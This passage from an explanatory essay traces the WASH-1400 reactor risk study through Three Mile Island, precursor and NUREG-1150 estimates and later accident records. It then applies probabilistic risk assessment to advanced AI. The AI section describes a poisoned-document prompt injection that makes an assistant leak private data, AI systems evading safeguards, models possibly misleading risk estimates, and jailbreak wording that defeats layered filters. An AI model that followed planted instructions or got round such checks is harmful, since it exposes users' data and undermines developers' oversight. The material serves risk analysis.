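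Von Hippel dissociated himself from this section of the group's report, which gives no reason for his decision. Kendall said on television in January 1979 that he did not consider the study dishonest, though he thought it "colored and slanted", perhaps inadvertently. Udall also doubted that there had been blatant dishonesty and called Rasmussen's work conscientious.

### The policy statement

The NRC responded to the Lewis group in a policy statement dated 18 January 1979. The text appears in Lewis (1979), a set of documents that Stephen Lewis sent to a licensing appeal board that March. He was a lawyer for the NRC's staff, not the Lewis who chaired the group.

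The commissioners accepted the group's findings and withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary. In its October 1975 press release, the NRC had called the study "a soundly based and impressive work" and repeated several of the Summary's comparisons. It had also assured the public that the team had carefully considered all the comments. The commissioners now agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and promised to make effective review part of the agency's risk assessment work.

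The NRC also said that it no longer regarded the study's central result, a numerical estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident, as reliable, and that nobody should use the study's absolute risk figures uncritically in regulation or public policy. It said it would review its past letters and statements that cited the study and correct them where necessary.

The commissioners told the staff to go on using parts of the study where the data and analytical techniques were good enough, and they supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisions.

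Robert MacNeil told viewers that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the report. John Taylor, who ran the reactor business at the manufacturer Westinghouse, replied that the agency had not done so and intended to use the report's techniques more effectively. The NRC's statement partly supports both men. The agency formally withdrew its endorsement only from the Summary, but it also rejected the overall risk figure that had made the study famous.

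### How the staff had used the study

In October 1978, before deciding on its response, the NRC had asked its staff to list every use of WASH-1400 in licensing. Harold Denton, who headed reactor regulation, reported the results that December:

| How the staff used the study | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| Relied on an absolute risk figure for a specific decision | 2 |
| Compared the relative risks of different options | 9 |
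| Illustrated or supported a conclusion, or helped choose between requirements | about 88 |
| Adjusted the study's values using other data | 12 |
| Used the method but not the numbers | 47 |
| Other | 8 |

Denton thought only three of these needed reconsideration. One was a review of the proposed Clinch River breeder reactor, in which the staff had used the study's estimates of how soon containment would fail. Another was the safety objective for failed scrams, which the staff had proposed relaxing, with the study's core-melt rate as a benchmark.

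The third was a warning from E. P. Epler about the direct-current power that reactors needed for their controls. In 1977 the staff had told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that the accident Epler described had a probability of 5 × 10^-9. It compared this with the study's core-melt figure:

(5 × 10^-9) / (5 × 10^-5) = 0.0001, or 0.01%

The staff also estimated that the chance of a core melt caused by a shared failure of both power supplies was below 5 × 10^-7, or 1% of the study's core-melt total. It called this contribution negligible and concluded that the public was adequately protected, though it planned more work. Denton's staff now recommended checking whether the analysis had used the square-root method, which the Lewis group had condemned. If it had, the estimate for a shared failure might be far too low, and comparing it with the core-melt total would not reveal the error.

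Denton concluded that the staff had generally used the study cautiously, to support judgments it had reached in other ways. He also acknowledged that most of the NRC's letters on the subject did not properly describe the uncertainties, and that staff might have used the results to improperly dismiss safety concerns. Demetrios Basdekas, an NRC engineer, had argued in a memorandum that reliance on the study had contributed to faulty decisions and misleading statements to Congress. Denton replied that nobody could tell from the record how much the study had influenced the staff's views.

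The survey could not settle that question because it relied on staff to report and classify their own uses of the study. Staff classified more than half of these uses as illustrating or supporting a conclusion. A low accident probability can discourage further work on a problem even when the official decision cites other reasons. The accident at Three Mile Island began on 28 March 1979, less than ten weeks after the policy statement.

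## Checking the estimates against later accidents

An accident record can rule out high accident rates long before it can confirm low ones. If core melts happen independently at a rate of λ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in *n* reactor-years is exp(−λ*n*). This falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3, so a clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above

3 / *n*

For the 300 reactor-years available in 1978, this gives the limit of one in 100 per reactor-year. Showing that the rate was no higher than the study's one in 20,000 would have taken 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or 600 years for a fleet of 100 US plants.

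One core melt in *n* reactor-years gives a central estimate of 1/*n* per reactor-year, with a 90% range from about 0.05/*n* to 4.7/*n*. A single accident can therefore be strong evidence against a low estimate if it happens when few reactor-years have accumulated. Such an accident occurred six months after the Lewis Committee reported.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania began at about four in the morning, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor went into emergency shutdown. Backup pumps failed to deliver water because of what Bartel describes as an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should have, but then stuck open while the control panel showed it as closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve. Operators misread the situation and turned off pumps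 they needed, and part of the core melted.

Rasmussen's team had anticipated much of what happened at Three Mile Island. A relief valve that sticks open acts as a small leak, and the team had ranked small leaks as the leading cause of core melts at Surry. It also found that human error mattered more than regulators supposed, and that most melts would do little harm outside the plant. At Three Mile Island, the melted fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, and people nearby received no significant dose.

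But the team's analysis of Surry contained no sequence in which operators switched off working pumps because they misread a meter. This is called an error of commission, a harmful action rather than a failure to act. The two plants also came from different manufacturers and had different steam generators, so their accident sequences are not directly comparable.

The presidential commission under John Kemeny that investigated the Three Mile Island accident pointed out that it was of the type WASH-1400 had found most probable for such a reactor. A later review committee, whose report Taylor (1990) sent to the NRC's commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, in effect called the accident the confirmation of a prediction. Rasmussen was a member of that committee, so its verdict is not neutral. The prediction was also broad, because small leaks and transients made up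 most of the calculated risk at Surry, and most core melts at a pressurised-water reactor would have fitted it. WASH-1400 still did better than the older safety reviews, which had concentrated on large pipe breaks.

The accident was harder to reconcile with the study's probability. US commercial reactors had run for about 430 reactor-years by the end of 1979. At the study's estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2%. Even at its upper bound of one in 4,000, the chance was only 10%. If the true rate were ten times the study's estimate, exactly one melt would have been about eight times as likely. This is substantial evidence that the estimate was too low for the plants of the 1970s, though an event with a 2% chance can still happen.

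The accident therefore weakened the study as reassurance for the public but strengthened it as a guide for regulators. The public had heard that reactor accidents were about as likely to kill large numbers of people as meteors, and within a few years a reactor had melted. But the study had also identified small leaks and operator errors as risks that regulators should worry about. The Kouts committee, whose chairman, Herbert Kouts, had also served in the Lewis group, wrote that the accident reversed the NRC's policy. The agency came to depend more and more on probabilistic analysis, only months after it had rejected the study's overall risk figure.

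### The precursor study

The Lewis group had recommended that the NRC analyse potentially serious events at working reactors in the same way that WASH-1400 analysed accidents. Because core melts are so rare, it is easier to study statistically the more common partial failures that could have led to one.

Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 for *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, a study done for the NRC under contract to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They reviewed 529 of the reports in detail and selected 169 events as precursors. An event qualified if a needed safety function failed completely, more than one function was degraded, or something unusual happened that could start an accident, such as a total loss of grid power.

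For each precursor they drew one event tree of what had happened and another of the accident it might have become. One example, in the minutes of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, ACRS (1983), comes from the Maine Yankee plant. After an ice storm in February 1973, ice stopped one emergency pump's supply valve from opening and kept another from opening fully. Nothing was leaking, so the plant did not need the pumps. The analysts asked how likely a small leak was while the valves were out of action, which they took to be 360 hours. If small leaks occur once in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance is

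(360 / 8,760) × 10^-3 ≈ 4 × 10^-5

The analysts then multiplied by the chance that the remaining safeguards would fail. They also adjusted system failure rates to allow for quick repairs. A fault that operators could easily correct from the control room counted as a tenth of a failure, one they could correct at the equipment counted as half, and one they could not correct in time counted in full.

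Minarick and Kukielka estimated the frequency of severe core damage by adding up the probabilities for the 52 most significant precursors and dividing by 432 reactor-years. The result was between 1.7 × 10^-3 and 4.5 × 10^-3 per reactor-year, or between one in 590 and one in 220, which was 34 to 90 times the core-melt estimate in WASH-1400. Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire, and a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California contributed most to the total.

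The individual parts of the calculation agreed much better with WASH-1400 than the total did. Most of the frequencies for initiating events and the failure probabilities for safety functions were within a factor of 10 of its values. That is a loose standard, however, because if two quantities in a product are each ten times too low, the product is a hundred times too low.

### The dispute over the precursor estimate

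The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had founded after Three Mile Island, recalculated the frequency and, according to a 1983 Nuclear Regulatory Commission memorandum, thought the original figure was about 30 times too high. Most of the argument was about how much credit to give operators. Where Minarick and Kukielka had counted a failure as 1, INPO counted it as 0.5, 0.1 or even 0.01, because it thought the staff would probably have fixed the fault in time.

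Dividing 4.5 × 10^-3 by 30 gives 1.5 × 10^-4, still three times the WASH-1400 median. At that rate, the expected number of accidents over 432 reactor-years is 0.065, so an estimate that low must give less than full weight to the accident that did happen.

A member of the NRC's own reactor regulation office made a better objection, telling ACRS that counting Three Mile Island as 1 biased the estimate. Suppose 100 events each have a one-in-100 chance of melting a core. On average, one of them will. If analysts count that event as 1 and each of the other 99 as 0.01, the total is 1.99, almost twice the correct figure. The precursor study had done much the same. At its upper estimate, 432 reactor-years should have produced 1.9 accidents, and Three Mile Island accounted for 1 of the 1.9.

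Minarick and Kukielka had also treated the failures in their event trees as independent. Further work suggested that allowing for dependence could cut the frequency to a third, or about one in 670 at the upper estimate. Allowing for dependence usually raises a calculated risk. It could lower the risk here because the analysts already had records of whole safety functions failing, so assuming independence could count related problems more than once.

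Some errors made the estimate too low. A second review of a tenth of the reports found four precursors that the first screening had missed. The study also gave a low rating to an earlier event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that closely resembled the start of the Three Mile Island accident, because the plant's report gave too little detail about how operators cut back the emergency cooling. A method that relies on plants' own reports can easily miss such operator errors.

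William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge centre, wrote in the preface that the estimate might be too low by a factor of 2 or 3, or too high by a factor of 10 or 100. He thought its difference from the WASH-1400 estimate might well not be statistically significant. The record of one accident in 432 reactor-years gives a 90% range of about one in 8,400 to one in 90 per reactor-year. The WASH-1400 median of one in 20,000 is below that range, but its upper bound of one in 4,000 is within it.

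Everyone agreed that the precursor figure described the past. Purple (1982), in *Board Notification*, told the NRC's licensing boards that the figure was not an agency position and that required changes to plants should remove about 85% of the risk. That would still leave a risk of between one in 3,900 and one in 1,500 per reactor-year. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's follow-up for 1980 and 1981, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, found signs that the frequency had fallen, though some of the decreases in the underlying failure rates were not statistically significant.

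### NUREG-1150 and its experts

The other main check was a new calculation. Within a year of Three Mile Island, several people had noticed that far less radioactivity had escaped than they would have expected from WASH-1400. The NRC reassessed how much radioactivity a damaged core would release, and then recalculated the risk in NUREG-1150, which covered Surry, Peach Bottom, Sequoyah in Tennessee, Zion in Illinois and Grand Gulf in Mississippi.

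Peer reviewers criticised the first draft, published in 1987, partly for the way it used expert opinion, so the project team redid that part with a formal procedure. It set up seven panels, six of them on what happens after the core is damaged, where data were scarcest. The team trained the panel members to state probabilities and gave them the relevant research. The experts then had several weeks to study, consult and do their own calculations. Each met privately with a trained interviewer, gave a probability distribution for each quantity, and wrote down the reasons. The team averaged the distributions, with equal weight for each expert, and used values drawn from them in the risk calculation.

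This was a clear improvement on opinions that nobody had recorded or explained. But the Kouts committee, which reviewed the second draft, found that the panels had too few people with practical engineering experience. Some members had to supply several thousand numbers. The committee also doubted that another set of experts would reproduce the results.

Small panels gave individuals a lot of influence. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had asked five specialists to weight eight models of how the ground shakes in an earthquake. One model received 20% of the average weight because the specialist who had devised it gave it all of his, while the other four gave it none. The committee identified that 20% weight as the main reason that Livermore's earthquake estimates were consistently higher than EPRI's. One person's judgment therefore accounted for much of the gap between the two sets of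 estimates, which had changed the calculated earthquake risk at Peach Bottom about 25-fold.

Estimates of human error could vary just as much. After a failed scram at a boiling-water reactor, operators may have only minutes to inject boron. The analysts put the chance of operators failing to do this at 2 in 100 for Peach Bottom and 1 in 10,000 for Grand Gulf. Conditions at Grand Gulf were, if anything, worse, because the operators had to fetch keys and the control room had two people available at first instead of three. The committee found no explanation in the documents for the 200-fold difference.

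The committee compared the new core-damage estimates with those in WASH-1400. The figures are medians per million reactor-years and exclude fires and earthquakes. The last two columns show how far the top of the stated range lay above the median.

| Plant | WASH-1400 | NUREG-1150 | Upper factor, WASH-1400 | Upper factor, NUREG-1150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 60 | 23 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Peach Bottom | 29 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

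Bartel describes the results as similar to those of WASH-1400, though the plants looked safer. This agreement is weaker evidence for the original numbers than it appears, because both plants had changed since 1975. Surry had connected the emergency systems of its two reactors so each could support the other, and Peach Bottom had added a way to vent its containment and better protection against failed emergency shutdowns. NUREG-1150 also included leaks from the seals of the main coolant pumps, which made small leaks at Surry ten times as likely. Modifications to the plant offset this increase, but Rasmussen's team had left out an important cause of accidents. At Zion, a seal leak after a loss of cooling water accounted for 85% of the estimated core-damage frequency of 3.4 × 10^-4. The owner promised improvements that would reduce the total to about 5 × 10^-5.

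The two studies also used the same basic method, so a weakness in it could affect both. After 15 years of research, the uncertainty stated in NUREG-1150 was hardly wider than the range the Lewis group had called too narrow. Better data may justify some of that confidence. But the committee noted that NUREG-1150 still left out errors of commission, accidents that start during shutdown, sabotage and the quality of a plant's management. The study had analysed fires and earthquakes at only two of the five plants. The committee advised caution about very low core-damage figures. It had more confidence in a low estimate for a large release if the estimate relied partly on a strong containment rather than mainly on core damage being extremely rare.

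The estimates of harm changed more than the core-melt rate. WASH-1400 assumed that every core melt would eventually breach the containment. NUREG-1150 found that Surry's containment would remain intact in 82% of cases, partly because tests suggested it could withstand 130 pounds per square inch instead of 80. Chemists had also recognised that iodine would combine with caesium into a water-soluble compound, so less iodine would escape.

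### Expected and observed core melts

By 2026 there was far more operating experience to compare with the 1975 estimate. US reactors had run for about 5,000 reactor-years, including the 432 in the precursor study and the years since, when an average of slightly under 100 reactors were running. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, put the world total at 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Adding about 400 reactor-years annually to the higher figure gives roughly 20,000 by 2026.

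The three accidents usually listed as core melts are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, where three reactors melted. The table compares these with the study's estimate of one in 20,000. It assumes that four-fifths of the world's reactor-years came from light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons. The study covered only light-water reactors, which excludes Chernobyl because its reactor was cooled by ordinary water but used graphite to slow the neutrons.

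| What counts | Melts | Observed rate per reactor-year | Expected from the study | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| World, Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 | 8% |
| World, every melted reactor | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Light-water reactors, Fukushima as one accident | 2 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.8 | 19% |
| Light-water reactors, every melted reactor | 4 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.8 | 0.9% |

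The study gave its estimate per reactor, so counting every reactor is the right way to measure the rate. But the small percentages in those rows assume that the melts were independent, and a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. Counting accidents is therefore a better way to judge whether the excess could be due to chance.

On that basis the record does not contradict the study. The observed rates are 2.5 to 5 times its median and closer to its mean, which is about 1.6 times the median. EPRI's claim that the median was too low by at most a factor of 4 also fits the record fairly well, although there was little evidence for it at the time. Counting more accidents would make the fit worse. Fuel partly melted at Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan, in 1966, and at the gas-cooled Saint-Laurent plant in France in 1969 and 1980. These were smaller events in other types of reactor,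 but anyone who counts Chernobyl against the study should either count them too or explain why not.

US reactors had one melt in their first 430 reactor-years, up to 1979, and none in the next 4,600 or so. If the precursor study's rates had continued, there should have been 8 to 21 more. Either the estimate was much too high or the changes after Three Mile Island worked. With Purple's 85% reduction, the expected number falls to between 1.2 and 3.1, and the chance of seeing none is between 31% and 5%. The clean record is therefore compatible with a high risk in the 1970s that regulators and owners then greatly reduced. It is also compatible with INPO's much lower estimate, and the count of melts is not enough to tell which is right.

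Later calculations are harder to reconcile with experience. Sornette and colleagues reported core-damage estimates of 10^-4 to 10^-5 per reactor-year for most existing plants, and about 10^-6 for new or heavily upgraded ones. Estimates for large releases were typically ten times lower. Even at a large-release rate of 10^-5 per reactor-year, about 0.1 large releases would have been expected worldwide by 2012, but there had been two. The chance of two or more at that rate is about one in 200. Excluding Chernobyl leaves only Fukushima, and the chance of at least one such accident is about 10%. Sornette and colleagues warned against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers.

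Fukushima exposed a weakness in how analysts calculated risk. The plant had emergency power after the earthquake but lost it when the tsunami arrived, and staff had to deal with several melting cores at once. Analysts had not considered this situation because they usually calculated risk for one reactor at a time.

### Statistical estimates after Fukushima

Sornette and colleagues tried to get round the shortage of core melts by studying smaller events. They used a database of 99 nuclear incidents and accidents that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The sizes of the losses followed a power law:

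Pr(loss ≥ *S*) = *C* / *S*^0.7

Under this formula, a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare. They compared it with the Rasmussen curve for 100 reactors, in which frequency falls much faster as losses grow, and concluded that such curves understated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Incidents became about 70% less frequent after Chernobyl, but the proportion that became very expensive did not change. They took this to mean that the industry had become better at preventing incidents but not at stopping them from getting worse.

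Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, extended the database to 174 events. They estimated that accidents causing at least $20 million of damage occurred at a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year, or about one a year worldwide. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the damage since 1946.

Neither result is a core-melt rate. Most of the events never came close to a melt, and a repair can cost $20 million without anyone having been in danger. The first database also mixed power reactors with other nuclear facilities and drew partly on press reports, which may miss small events, especially early ones. It counted lost production and damage to the plant itself, whereas WASH-1400 calculated the harm from escaped radioactivity. Three Mile Island would therefore appear at very different points on the two curves, because it cost its owner heavily but did little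 harm to its neighbours. The hundredfold discrepancy thus overstates the error in the study's estimate of public risk.

The paper anticipated the objection that it had combined different technologies and periods, so it divided the data by date and found the same power law each time. This supports the shape of the curve, but it cannot show that the worst losses at a modern plant will follow the same pattern as much smaller ones.

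### The dispute over vindication

Wellock, the NRC's historian, thinks the AEC's gamble succeeded. In his account, the study's credibility "was restored" because it had identified the weaknesses behind Three Mile Island, and its greatest legacy was to make accident risk knowable. Robert Budnitz, who had helped write the Lewis group's criticisms, came to a similar view. Bartel quotes him as saying, 40 years later, that the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

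The evidence strongly supports the study as a guide to what needed fixing, but support for its frequencies is weaker. The pump-seal leaks at Surry and the operators' actions at Three Mile Island are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing important was missing. The study's total came fairly close to the later record even though the team had underestimated some risks and overlooked others, probably because overestimates partly offset these errors. There is no guarantee that errors would offset one another in estimates for other plants.

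Critics such as the sociologist John Downer argue that nobody can establish a very low failure rate by calculation. Every test and model depends on judgments about how well it represents the real machine, and only experience can show whether those judgments were right. On this view, an accident such as Fukushima reveals an assumption that the analysts did not know was wrong, so it is more than bad luck at known odds.

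Downer's objection applies fully to very low accident rates but less to higher ones. The world has accumulated enough experience to check an average of one melt in several thousand reactor-years, and the 1975 estimate was within a factor of about five. Confirming a rate of one in a million reactor-years would take 3 million reactor-years without a melt, or about 7,500 years with 400 reactors. An owner also cannot check the figure for an individual plant. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) explains that people read the inverse of a plant's core-damage frequency as the expected time between such events, but most operating plants have had no such event from which to measure that time.

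### Risk assessment in US regulation

The NRC has mostly used PRA in ways that do not require the total to be exact. By 1990 it required owners to use some level of PRA to look for weak points in their plants, and it had decided that every new plant must have a PRA. In 1988 it adopted a rule on station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power, which WASH-1400 had identified as an important accident. Owners have also used PRA to find better protection against flooding, improve pump seals and choose which accidents to practise in training.

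In 1995 the commissioners called for greater use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. They said it should complement the older deterministic rules and defence in depth, the use of several independent barriers. Bartel recounts that guidance on using PRA to change a plant's licence conditions followed in 1998, and guidance on judging the quality of a PRA followed in 2004. A 2012 proposal for a formal risk-management framework had led to no policy action by 2016.

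The 1998 guide, Regulatory Guide 1.174, combines the two approaches. An owner who wants to relax a requirement calculates how much the change would raise the core-damage frequency, which is less demanding than estimating the plant's total risk. The guide treats an increase below 10^-6 per reactor-year as very small, and the NRC would not normally consider one above 10^-5. The owner must also show that the plant would keep adequate safety margins and defence in depth.

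In 2026, US regulators still use PRA alongside fixed design requirements. A plant with a very low calculated core-melt rate must still have emergency cooling and a way to contain the radioactivity if that cooling fails.

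## Risk models and developers' risk reports for advanced AI

Since 2025, researchers have tried to calculate the risks of advanced AI with methods that engineers developed for reactors. They study general-purpose AI systems, which learn from huge amounts of text and other data and can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The risks include people using these systems to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and humans losing control of the systems. Some AI developers have also begun to publish risk reports, in which they argue that such catastrophes are unlikely.

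### What carries over from reactors

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, name WASH-1400 as a particular inspiration. In their view, it showed that analysts can divide a complex failure into smaller events, give each a probability and combine the results. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues start from Stan Kaplan and John Garrick's 1981 definition, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. By this definition, an AI model's score on a test of hacking skill is not a risk estimate. Like the amount of radioactive material in a reactor core, it describes a source of risk, and the harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they attack and how good the defences are.

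The method is harder to apply to AI. A fault tree needs parts with known failure rates. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, but nobody can divide a neural network that way, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. That behaviour also changes whenever the developer retrains the model or releases a new one. Unlike a reactor valve, a capable AI system may also find ways around its safeguards, and so fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare the task to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself".

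Another difference is that analysts of AI risk have to include deliberate misuse, because many of the scenarios that concern them most involve criminals or terrorists. Rasmussen's team could leave out sabotage and still estimate the risk of accidents.

Touzet and colleagues also examined how five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, use risk calculations. All five combined probabilities with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events, as US reactor regulation does. AI developers can offer few such guarantees because they cannot predict a model's behavior from its design. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe.

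### The PRA for AI framework

Wisakanto and her co-authors, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, turned the reactor method into a procedure that assessors can follow in a spreadsheet. The 2025 version was still in its first user tests.

The assessor starts by listing the system's characteristics in four groups: its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could affect. For each characteristic, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if it alone reached its highest plausible level. The system might cause harm by failing at a useful task or by carrying out a harmful one. Reactor analysts deal almost entirely with the first kind of harm.

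The assessor then writes each scenario as a chain of events. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that looks up information in a store of documents. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant adds it to the store. When someone later asks an ordinary question, the assistant retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker. The assessor can work forwards from the system's characteristics, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree.

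Next, the assessor rates the harm on a six-level scale, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. There are nine levels of likelihood over a chosen period. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than 1 in 10^12. To choose a level, the assessor estimates the steps separately:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

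With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the formula gives 0.001. The formula is valid even when the steps are connected, provided that the assessor estimates each probability given the steps before it.

A table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. Team members make their estimates separately, compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate not ruled out in discussion. They must also record their evidence and assumptions, which should make the result easier to trace than WASH-1400's calculations were.

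The AI framework's report card can understate the total risk because it shows the highest risk level in each group, whereas Rasmussen's team added up the frequencies of its accident sequences. Suppose an assessor finds 50 independent scenarios, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing the same level of harm. The chance that at least one will happen is about 5%, but the report card would show the risk level for a one-in-1,000 chance. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a reader could notice the understatement.

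The likelihood levels may also be too narrow. Wisakanto and colleagues intend the width of each level to replace a separate uncertainty estimate, but a level that spans a factor of 10 allows for an error of only about a factor of 3 on either side of its middle. The Lewis group thought a factor of 5 was too small for reactors, which had far better data than advanced AI has. Assessors can give a scenario more than one level, and they probably should when it has no precedent.

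### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The research organisation SaferAI has gone further and built models that express risk as a range in dollars. Jackson and colleagues describe how the models work. The modellers choose a type of cyberattack and divide it into steps, using a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. They estimate from historical data how much damage such attacks do without AI. Experts then judge how much an AI system would change four inputs: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. They base their judgments partly on the system's scores on two sets of hacking problems, Cybench and BountyBench.

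The modellers fit a Beta distribution to the experts' estimates of each probability. This distribution stays between 0 and 1, so it avoids the impossible values that a wide log-normal gave for the control rods. A Monte Carlo calculation then combines the inputs into a range for the expected damage per year. The modellers found that AI increased the estimated risk across the types of attack they studied, either because attacks succeeded more often or because more people could carry them out.

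The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attacks per attacker per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 1% | 2% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Damage per year | $10 million | $72 million |

Suppose each of the four inputs with AI is uncertain by a factor of 2 in each direction, with log-normal distributions for simplicity. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty factor for the product is 4, and the range is $18 million to $288 million. If all four are too high or too low together, the factor is 16, and the range is $4.5 million to $1.15 billion. The median is $72 million either way, but the mean rises from about $103 million to about $298 million.

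AI modellers therefore face the same problem as analysts who drew a separate failure rate for each of two identical valves. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, an assumption Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these connections takes a lot of data because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten inputs. A Bayesian network is a diagram that can represent the connections by giving each event's probability for every combination of its causes. But the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no cause, and a standard network cannot include feedback, such as defenders changing their methods after an attack.

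The inputs also depend heavily on opinion. Experts who understand both AI and the relevant field are scarce, so some modellers have asked AI models to stand in for them. The models' answers can correlate well with those of human experts, but that does not show that either set is accurate. Using AI systems to estimate their own danger is also partly circular, and a capable enough model might have reasons to give a misleading answer.

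No one can yet check these models against the catastrophes they describe, because none has happened. The nuclear precursor study could draw on some 19,400 reports of smaller events, but Jackson and colleagues say that AI near misses are poorly documented. They also warn that a model covering only some of the possible scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk. Such a bound can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough.

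### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has summed up its risk assessments in words rather than probabilities. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Two other colleagues and METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report.

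In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It called the risk very low but higher than for previous models, and disclosed errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models that existed on 15 July. It raised the rating for the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. This is a sound reason to raise a rating, since wider uncertainty can increase the expected harm even if the central estimate stays the same.

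The argument about misalignment has eight claims, which partly resemble an accident sequence. Several concern whether a model is dangerously misaligned, and others whether the company's safeguards, such as automated monitoring, would then prevent a catastrophe. For example, Anthropic argues that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely", and that if it existed, the safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

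Such phrases leave a lot to the reader unless each has a number attached. Someone who takes "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely" as 70% would put the chance of both misalignment and inadequate safeguards at

0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3%

Someone who takes them as 5% and 55% would get 2.25%, more than seven times as much. Phrases also make mistakes harder to spot. The summary of Anthropic's technical report on the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 originally called the alignment risk "low" where the main text said "very low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected it in June 2026. Readers could find this error only by comparing the two passages, whereas readers of WASH-1400's Summary could find its contradiction about deaths by multiplying two numbers.

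The August report also covered chemical and biological weapons and automated research, in which AI could advance science faster than people can manage the dangers. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, points out that the company had become less confident in this rating because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported this drop in confidence.

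METR's reviews of Anthropic's reporting on risks from automated R&D show why the argument and the conclusion need separate checks. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". Like the Lewis group's finding, this left open what the risk was. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered in August was low, but the reviewers thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

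### Three safeguards and a shared cause

Developers often rely on several safeguards at once, so their arguments depend on how often the safeguards fail together. Take an invented example. A developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, filters the requests before the model receives them, and filters its answers. Each safeguard misses one dangerous request in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss one request in a million. Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables all three, such as a code that neither filter can read and that the model's training did not cover. As in the beta-factor model, the chance that all three fail is then about

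0.1 × 10^-2 = 10^-3

With a million dangerous requests a year, the first figure predicts one success and the second predicts 1,000.

An AI developer can test these figures by sending 10,000 varied requests through all three safeguards. If the second figure is right, there should be about ten complete failures; if the first is right, there will almost certainly be none. A computer can run such a test quickly and repeat it after every change. Reactor operators would have needed decades to learn as much about scram failures.

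But the test measures the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. Attackers do not choose their requests at random. Once they find wording that gets past all three safeguards, they can reuse and share it, and the failure rate for that wording is 100% until the developer notices.

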